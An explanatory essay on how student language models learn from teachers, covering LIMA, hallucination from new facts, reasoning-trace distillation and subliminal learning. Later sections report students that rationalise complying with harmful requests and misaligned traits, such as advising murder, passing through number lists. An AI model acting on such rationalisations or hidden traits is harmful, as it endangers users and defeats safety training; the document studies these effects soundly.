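Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

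"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 750 questions and answers from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, plus 250 examples written or chosen by hand. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples.

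LIMA's results show that a developer can produce a good assistant with very little data and no teacher. They are weaker evidence about the model's knowledge, because they rely on crowd workers' preferences, and a weak imitator had matched ChatGPT on the same kind of measure. The comparison with Alpaca may also reflect answer length, since judges often prefer longer answers. LIMA's training examples averaged about 750 tokens, while Alpaca's answers averaged about 65.

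The hypothesis was also too vague to test because it didn't define "knowledge" or "format". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that studies such as LIMA show only that superficial methods work to some degree. Other critics pointed out that many abilities keep improving with much more fine-tuning.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make it precise. They ask how short a program can be if it has access to a model's weights and must reach a given score on a task:

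$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here T is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's weights and P_θ a program that can use them. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. If a short program makes a pretrained model good at solving grade-school problems, most of what the task requires must already have been in the weights.

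The tests covered arithmetic, translation and instruction following on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. But getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers' own fine-tuning, far shorter programs reached the same scores. So pretraining makes strong performance possible, and fine-tuning can make it much easier to reach. Program length doesn't include the data and computation needed to find the program, which may be large even for an ability that fits in 151 kilobytes.

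### Whether new facts teach a student to guess

Training on a teacher's answers might do harm if the student lacks the teacher's knowledge. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. His example was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. A model that already associates the film with the title *Solo* learns to answer using knowledge from its earlier training, while a model that has never encountered the title learns to guess. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would invent facts more often.

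Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that the student may learn to make up an answer when only the teacher knows the fact, and to answer "I don't know" where the teacher did, even if the student knows the fact. Goldberg proposed using reinforcement learning, which penalizes a model for its own wrong answers.

One reader of the essay objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer invented facts after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Another argued that training all the weights might simply teach the student the new fact, as pretraining does.

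Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked it each question 170 times, using different sample questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. This was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of facts, which differed in how reliably the original model had got them right. They scored each copy twice, once when it did best on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 epochs, and once at the end of training, after 50.

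| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Barely known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

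Before any fine-tuning, the model always answered questions about the well-known facts correctly. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, it had memorised all its training answers but got only 55.8% of the well-known facts right. So a model can learn new facts from fine-tuning and still get worse at recalling old ones. Training on unknown facts about where places are could also produce wrong answers to other kinds of question, such as who founded a company.

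A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

N is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers count the known and unknown facts in it that the model has learned so far. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning the known half adds 3.65 points, and learning the unknown half then subtracts 4.15 points. The model learned known facts much faster, so the benefit came before the harm. When the model performed best, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference.

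This kind of damage probably doesn't explain the lower scores of Gudibande's imitation models, because they were trained on each conversation only once and the damage in Gekhman's experiment appeared much later in training. The change in answer format is a better explanation. Schulman's warning matters more for a developer who repeats fact-heavy answers many times.

Gekhman and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers that is closer to imitation. Those researchers trained one copy of a model on text the model had written on its own, and another copy on text it had written with the help of retrieved documents. The second copy was less accurate about facts, probably because the documents contained facts that the model didn't know.

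Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the harm. When half the training facts were unknown, a model trained on the original answers got 43.0% of questions right at its best point and 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replacements, the model answered 58.7% and then 55.6% of the questions, and got 61.8% of those right both times. After 50 epochs, it therefore answered about 34% of all questions correctly instead of 39%, but wrong answers fell from 61% to 21%. Anyone imitating a stronger model could do the same without reinforcement learning, but would first have to find out what the student knows, which took Gekhman's team more than 15 million queries.

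The experiment used one model and very short answers, so the size of the effect may differ for an assistant that writes whole paragraphs. It is also unclear whether the model learns a habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A student might then give wrong answers because the new answers displace the right ones.

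The results support only part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model scored at most 3.2% on test questions about unknown facts, so almost all its knowledge came from pretraining. But training on facts the model partly knew, instead of facts it knew well, raised its accuracy on other partly known facts from 60.1% to 69.9%. Both training sets had the same format, so fine-tuning must also have improved the model's use of its existing knowledge.

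### Small models that beat the original ChatGPT

Small models have since caught up with the ChatGPT of 2023 on many of these tests. The table compares the scores that Wang and colleagues measured with those of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, as reported in *T5Gemma 2* (2025), though the test settings differ somewhat.

| Test | LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT | ChatGPT, 2023 | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
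| GSM8K | 27.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| BBH | 40.4 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.1 | 72.2 | 70.7 |

Much of this progress came before fine-tuning. The research institute Ai2 has released several generations of its open OLMo models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter base models:

| Base model | Pretraining compute (10²³ operations) | MMLU | GSM8K | Natural Questions |
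|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1.0 | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.8 |
| OLMo, April 2024 version | 1.0 | 54.3 | 27.7 | 29.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 36.9 |

The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that Wang and colleagues trained on their best mixture scored 59.2 on MMLU and 59.0 on GSM8K. OLMo 2 beat both scores without any instruction tuning. The April 2024 version of OLMo used no more computation than the original, so its improvement must have come from better data or methods. This supports Gudibande and colleagues' advice to improve base models.

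It doesn't follow that teachers contributed little. Pretraining text can itself include material that other models wrote, in which case some of the credit for a better base model belongs to a teacher. A better base model can also gain more from the same fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human and GPT-written answers:

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
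|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 3.0 | 13.5 | 25.0 | 32.6 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 3.5 | 16.0 | 25.8 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 10.0 | 25.0 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA 2 | 2 trillion | 12.0 | 37.0 | 41.8 | 49.2 |

LLaMA and LLaMA 2 were almost equally bad at arithmetic before fine-tuning, which raised LLaMA 2's score by 25 points and LLaMA's by 15. The extra 10 points required both LLaMA 2's better pretraining and the fine-tuning, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. On MMLU, LLaMA 2 gained less than LLaMA because it had already learned more of what the test requires.

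Factual recall has improved much less than reasoning. Between the first OLMo and OLMo 2, the GSM8K score rose by 58 points and the Natural Questions score by 12. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter chat model scored about 80% on MMLU, well above the original ChatGPT, but only about 25% on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The other models in the comparison scored between 26% and 37% on PopQA.

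## How far reasoning ability transfers through worked solutions

Developers who imitated ChatGPT trained their models mostly on finished answers. Since early 2025, many developers have instead trained student models on reasoning traces, and the gains in mathematics and programming have been much larger.

A trace contains the work that a finished answer leaves out. One problem in *DeepSeek-R1* is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, gives a student almost no hint of how to find it. The obvious method, squaring both sides twice, leads to an awkward fourth-degree equation. An easier method is to write y for √(a + x), so that x² = a − y and y² = a + x. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives y = x + 1, which leaves a quadratic in x.

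The paper shows how an early version of R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from a base model with reinforcement learning alone, approached the problem. The model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "wait" several times and went back to the original equation. A student that trains on text like this sees the intermediate steps and how a solver reacts when a method isn't working. It learns to write down partial results that it can use later, instead of producing the answer all at once.

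### DeepSeek's students

Of the 800,000 R1 answers that DeepSeek used to train its six students, roughly 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest were answers to general requests such as writing tasks. DeepSeek published these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
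| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 14-billion-parameter student started as the base model Qwen2.5-14B, which Ren and colleagues later measured at 8.0% on AIME 2024. The student gained 61.7 points, closing 86% of the 71.8-point gap to R1. On GPQA, which depends more on knowing facts, it closed 71% of the gap.

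The 1.5-billion-parameter student closed at most 36% of the gap on AIME, whatever its starting score. That figure (28.9/79.8) assumes it started at zero, the starting score that would give the largest share. The larger student closed more than twice as much of the gap, although both trained on the same data.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter base model, for more than 10,000 steps, to see whether a small model could do as well without a teacher:

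| Training of the same 32B base model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1's answers | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, helps to explain the difference. To train R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and software gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

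$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in 16 is right and earns a reward of 1, the right answer's A_i is 3.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one right answer in only 15% of its groups of 16. Most of R1's traces, by contrast, show the student a complete successful solution.

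The same method worked far better on DeepSeek's own base model, which has 671 billion parameters. It raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. A large model can apparently discover approaches that a small one rarely finds on its own but can learn by copying. But DeepSeek's comparison doesn't count the cost of training R1, so it shows only that distillation is better for someone who already has a strong teacher.

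Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison by training Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates with either SFT or GRPO on the same questions. SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 66.0%, while the better of two GRPO runs reached 19.7%. This result probably exaggerates the advantage of traces, because 640 updates is very short for reinforcement learning and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

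### A thousand examples

Two projects from early 2025 achieved large gains with about a thousandth of DeepSeek's data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 Gemini traces, which raised the number of AIME problems it solved from 8 to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected instead raised the number only to 16. The first version of the LIMO paper reports that the same model scored 57.1% on AIME after training on 817 solutions.

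LIMO takes this as evidence that a modern base model already has the knowledge it needs, and that a few good demonstrations are enough to make it reason at length. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to reasoning. A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics that was missing from the pretraining data of a model this size.

Small sets produce only part of the gain. Training on a thousand Gemini traces raised the student's AIME score by 23 points. DeepSeek's student of the same size finished 46 points above the Gemini student's starting score, about twice the improvement. The comparison is rough because the teachers differed and DeepSeek started from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one.

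### New ability or ability the base model already had

Researchers have tried to settle the question by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem at least once, they count the problem as within its existing ability. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected pass@n is

$$\text{pass@}n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. Training that raises this chance to 50% also raises pass@1 to 50%, but pass@256 only rises from 92% to 100%. A large rise in pass@1 with little change in pass@256 therefore suggests that training made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

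*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern for reinforcement learning, but not for distillation. The paper compares four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, one trained with reinforcement learning, and the student that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. DeepSeek's student had a clearly higher pass@n than the base model at every n. The paper concludes that the student had learned new ways of reasoning from R1, while reinforcement learning could only make the base model better at using the ones it already had.

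This is good evidence that distillation does more than improve reliability, but pass@n can't distinguish a new ability from a very rare one. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@256 is 2.5%. Training that raises the success rate to 1% per attempt would raise pass@256 to 92%, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. Some of the difference may also come from students finishing more of their attempts, as it did when training ran for more epochs.

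*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) instead attributes the higher pass@n to new knowledge in the traces. The researchers compared DeepSeek's student with one they trained on a teacher's answers only to questions that the base model already got right in some attempts. Their student became more accurate but did not solve a wider range of problems. They conclude that it had learned the teacher's way of reasoning, and that DeepSeek's student could solve more because it had also learned facts and methods from harder questions. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowledge, because DeepSeek's training set also differed in other ways. The researchers also inferred that this set contained new knowledge without examining it.

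This explanation would reconcile the evidence from pass@n with the success of very small training sets. A thousand traces may be enough to teach a model to reason at length with what it already knows, while learning to solve problems it could not solve before takes many more examples. Sheikh's experiment with multiplication in base 7 fits this, since a student that could hardly do the task learned it much better from varied examples than from repeated ones.

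A teacher can also help reinforcement learning go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@n to find problems at or beyond the edge of a base model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The limit on reinforcement learning is therefore not absolute, although here a teacher provided what the model was not finding by itself.

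### The same mathematics with and without traces

A more direct approach is to change what the training text contains and see which part the student needed. Ren and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on five sets of about 20,000 examples:

- mathematics problems with full traces and final solutions from Qwen3-32B
- the same problems and final solutions, with the traces removed
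- the same problems with the human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are short and often skip steps
- traces from Qwen3-32B for the number puzzle Countdown
- programming problems with traces from QwQ-32B

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0% | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
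| Mathematics without traces | 17.0% | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown traces | 41.7% | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Programming traces | 60.3% | 95.7% | 66.9% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

Almost all the improvement on AIME came from the reasoning traces. The student gained 51.3 points with them and 2.3 without, though the problems and final solutions were the same in both training sets. The traces also added far more training text and led the student to write much longer answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of longer reasoning. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, training on the final solutions alone worked slightly better.

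Training on the NuminaMath solutions lowered every score in the table. Programming scores may have fallen partly because the model failed to stop generating. When Ren and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version on these solutions, its programming answers grew from about 1,500 tokens to 13,800, while its mathematics answers got shorter.

The Countdown result is strong evidence that the student already had much of the ability. Given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 19, a solver might try 3 + 5 + 8, get 16, discard it, and eventually find 3 × 8 − 5. A trace like this shows how to search and check, but contains no geometry, algebra or number theory. Training on such traces still raised the AIME score by 27 points, about eight more problems and just over half the gain from mathematics traces. The student must already have known most of the mathematics for those problems. Programming traces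 produced nearly 90% of the AIME gain from mathematics traces, though programming problems often involve some mathematics and these traces came from a different teacher.

The results differed for InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model from another developer. Mathematics traces raised its MATH500 score from 53.7% to 80.3%, but Countdown traces raised it only to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a student can apply a general method of searching and checking only if it knows enough about the subject. For a student like this one, the mathematical content of the traces seems to matter much more.

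Even in Qwen3-14B, the habit of rechecking work was partly new. Ren's team counted phrases that signal rechecking, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Before training, the model wrote fewer than one per 1,000 tokens on GPQA and none in its programming answers. After half an epoch, it wrote about 15 per 1,000 tokens in its correct GPQA answers. So the base model had the knowledge but rarely rechecked its work, and whether training gave it a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

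Going back over the work was not always useful. After one epoch, wrong GPQA answers contained more than twice as many phrases that signal rechecking per 1,000 tokens as right ones (26.8 against 12.3), but by the eighth epoch the rates were almost equal. Hard questions produce more changes of mind, but that alone wouldn't explain why the difference disappeared. The student probably learned the phrases before it learned when to act on them.

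### Students that copied only the length

Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 base model on the mathematics problems, both with and without the traces:

| Student | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Tokens per MATH500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 5.7% | 58.9% | 1,700 |
| 1.7B | With traces | 5.0% | 56.2% | 16,800 |
| 1.7B | Without traces | 5.7% | 59.5% | 1,400 |
| 4B | None | 11.0% | 70.8% | 1,200 |
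| 4B | With traces | 30.7% | 86.2% | 7,600 |
| 4B | Without traces | 11.7% | 74.3% | 1,200 |
| 8B | None | 12.0% | 76.8% | 900 |
| 8B | With traces | 47.7% | 90.1% | 6,600 |
| 8B | Without traces | 13.3% | 77.4% | 1,000 |
| 14B | None | 14.7% | 77.8% | 1,100 |
| 14B | With traces | 66.0% | 95.1% | 5,300 |

The larger the student, the more it gained from the traces and the fewer tokens it needed. After training, the smallest student wrote answers ten times as long and got slightly worse at mathematics. Its answers on AIME averaged 29,900 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so most must have reached the limit.

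On one number theory problem, this student found the right candidates early on, then wrote dozens of times that it would check 17, 53 and 71, without reaching a conclusion. The 14-billion-parameter student checked each number, confirmed the result by another method and gave the correct answer. When a user asked about learning badminton, the small student kept restarting its explanation and used tennis terms such as "deuce".

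Ren's team had both students score the same 11 training traces, about 122,000 tokens in all, to see what the small student had failed to learn. At 9.3% of positions, the larger student gave the teacher's token at least 2.7 times the probability that the small one did. The reverse was true at 1.2%. The words on which the larger student had the biggest advantage included "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check". Ren's team conclude that the small student had learned to carry out calculations fairly well but not when to change approach or check a result. However, both students had trained on these traces eight times, so some of the larger one's advantage may come from remembering them better.

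A model of this size can learn from traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 83.9% on MATH500, though it started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised for mathematics, and its training set was about 40 times as large. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small students got worse after training on a limited number of long traces and recovered when given more. Their own smallest student fell to 42.9% on MATH500 after half an epoch and had mostly recovered by the end of training. A developer with a very small student and only a few thousand problems is probably better off with short solutions.

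Outside the subject they cover, traces can also make answers longer without making them more accurate. The 4-billion-parameter student rose from 14.6% to 37.9% on GPQA with traces and to 38.2% without them, but its answers were about eight times as long with traces. Its starting score was well below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of both gains must have come from learning to give one of the four options.

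### What a commercial model's visible answers teach

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually show only a summary of their models' reasoning, or just the final response. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a small student can learn from such summaries. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 5,000 problems from each of two sets, using either bare answers or the summarised reasoning of three commercial models.

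| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The large gain on GSM8K starts from a score of 0.8%, which is far too low to measure the model's arithmetic. Meta's first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, from 2023, already solved 10% of these problems when the prompt contained eight worked examples. Without such examples, a base model may not answer in a form that the scoring software recognises, or may not answer at all.

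Training on bare answers should have solved that problem, yet it raised the score only to 3.4%. Format could still have mattered, because bare answers teach a student to state a number immediately, and a small model can rarely do several steps of arithmetic that way. The summaries taught the student to write out its working before answering, which a base model can often do already if the prompt shows it how. A fairer comparison would put worked examples in the untrained model's prompt or train the student on its own correct solutions, but Allouah and colleagues did neither.

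In an experiment by He et al., training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on its own correct solutions, without any teacher, produced almost two thirds of the gain from ordinary distillation. The proportion could be quite different for Llama on GSM8K, but it would be surprising if most of a 50-point gain from 5,000 problems were new mathematical ability.

On MATH, the summaries added between 0.8 and 5.1 points to what the student learned from bare answers. The student may have been too small to use solutions to harder problems, as Ren's smallest one was, and the summaries may leave out steps that it needed. Missing steps can't be the main reason, though, because the same student reached only 15.2% on MATH, and about 57% on GSM8K, when the paper's other experiments trained it on full traces. Those traces came from a free 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers,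 and the student learned about as much from them as from the commercial models. The DeepSeek model itself scored 87.2% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH, so the student closed about 65% of the gap between its starting score and the teacher's on GSM8K and 23% on MATH. Both percentages overstate the gain because the student's starting scores were artificially low.

Meta reports that its instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B scores 77.7% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. The test settings differ, but the base model could evidently learn much more than it did from a few thousand summaries.

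Some companies do not show their models' reasoning, so a student can train only on the final responses, which usually still explain the solution. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on final responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The student's score rose from 27.2% to 42.8% on GSM8K and from 15.0% to 23.4% on MATH500. Adding a plausible reconstruction of the missing working raised the scores to 51.8% and 29.8%. The final responses alone produced 64% of the larger gain on GSM8K and 57% on MATH500.

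These results come from single runs, and format again explains part of them. The untrained student scored 0.2% on a four-option science test, where guessing would earn 25%, so it was clearly failing to give usable answers. Ren's three larger Qwen students started with much higher scores and gained at most 2.3 points on AIME from final solutions without traces. Such solutions seem to help most when a student hasn't yet learned to set out a solution, and much less on problems that require a long search.

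## What else the student takes from the teacher: refusals, errors and hidden traits

Companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. The evidence seems mixed on whether a student trained on such a model's answers will refuse them too.

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tested their imitators of ChatGPT on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that can lead a model to write offensive text, and used an automatic service to rate the output. Students trained on more ChatGPT answers wrote less toxic text because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The researchers saw this as a real benefit of imitation, since a developer gets some of OpenAI's safety work without paying people to write training examples.

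According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), models that other companies train on Claude's answers without permission are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this.

Ren and colleagues measured how training on reasoning traces affects refusals. They trained copies of three base models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and InternLM2.5-20B) on their mathematics problems and final solutions, with or without the traces. They then gave the models harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test. GPT-4.1 rated each response, and only the most harmful rating counted as a successful attack. Training with traces made all three models comply much more often, while training without them had a much smaller effect.

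Before training, the models often refused in a sentence. After training on traces, they tended to begin with a warning, reason that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details with some caveats. Ren's team used simple rules to detect this self-justification and found it in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. During training with traces, its frequency correlated at 0.98 with the rate of successful attacks. The team suggests that the student learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusal.

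Some of the increase may come simply from the students giving better answers. A base model often gives rambling or useless answers, which wouldn't get the most harmful rating, so any training that improves its answers could raise the number that do. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the Qwen students trained without traces followed instructions better than those trained with them, yet their safety fell much less.

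These results are compatible, because fine-tuning only makes the teacher's tokens more probable on the kinds of prompt in the training set. Gudibande's team used conversations on all kinds of subjects, which presumably included requests ChatGPT had declined. Ren's training set contained only mathematics, so it had no refusals to copy, and the habit of long reasoning weakened the student's existing tendency to refuse. Anthropic reports that the companies it accuses mostly asked Claude for reasoning, programming and tool use. Such answers contain few refusals, so Anthropic's prediction is plausible for students trained only on them.

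The tests also measure different things. A model can write politely and still explain how to do something dangerous, so a low toxicity score doesn't mean it refuses harmful requests.

A developer can also choose which kinds of caution to copy. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those topics.

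### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

A student can also acquire a trait that never appears in its training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
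2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

In Cloud's main experiment, the teacher and student were both GPT-4.1. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

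Harmful traits passed to the student in the same way. Cloud's team used a misaligned teacher that gave malicious answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the teacher's lists. The student still gave some harmful answers. Live Science took the title of its article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from the student's reply to a test prompt containing a complaint about a husband.

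In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that filtering left some meaningful references to the trait in the data. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were linked to a trait.

A Qwen model trained on GPT-4.1's numbers did not acquire the preference for owls, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Owls*. This is stronger evidence that the lists contained no ordinary hint about owls, because Qwen, a different base model, should have been able to learn from such a hint too.

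### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud's team explained this with an argument about gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one also changes how it does others.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its score for naming owls is a, and its score for writing a certain number is a + b. To make a teacher that names owls more often, a developer raises a to 1.2, which also raises the number score from 2 to 2.2. A student starts with both weights at 1 and trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises each of them to 1.1. The student's owl score has risen half as much as the teacher's, although it never trained on owls. In a model whose number score didn't depend on any weight used for owls, training on the number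 score would leave the owl score unchanged.

The general argument works in the same way. Let Δ_T be a small change that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix that records how much each weight affects each output on the unrelated prompts. The trait then shifts the teacher's outputs on those prompts by about JΔ_T. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the learning rate. Comparing the two directions gives

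$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and moves towards it whenever the trait has changed the teacher's outputs on the unrelated prompts. In the example, with η = 0.5, both sides equal 0.02. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, so the right-hand side is no longer a square and can be negative.

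The proof covers only one small training step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof does not guarantee that the two directions stay aligned after the first step. In its experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, continued alignment explained the transfer.

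Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also found evidence that the trait passes through the weights rather than the meaning of the text. Adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the training settings. They used LoRA and varied its rank, which determines how many weights it adds to the model. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

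The preference also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, and without any system prompt it named wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Nief's team conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. It also occurred with full fine-tuning of the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of small open models. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. For each pairing, they trained many students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared these students with controls whose teachers had none. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student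 did, and the typical increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
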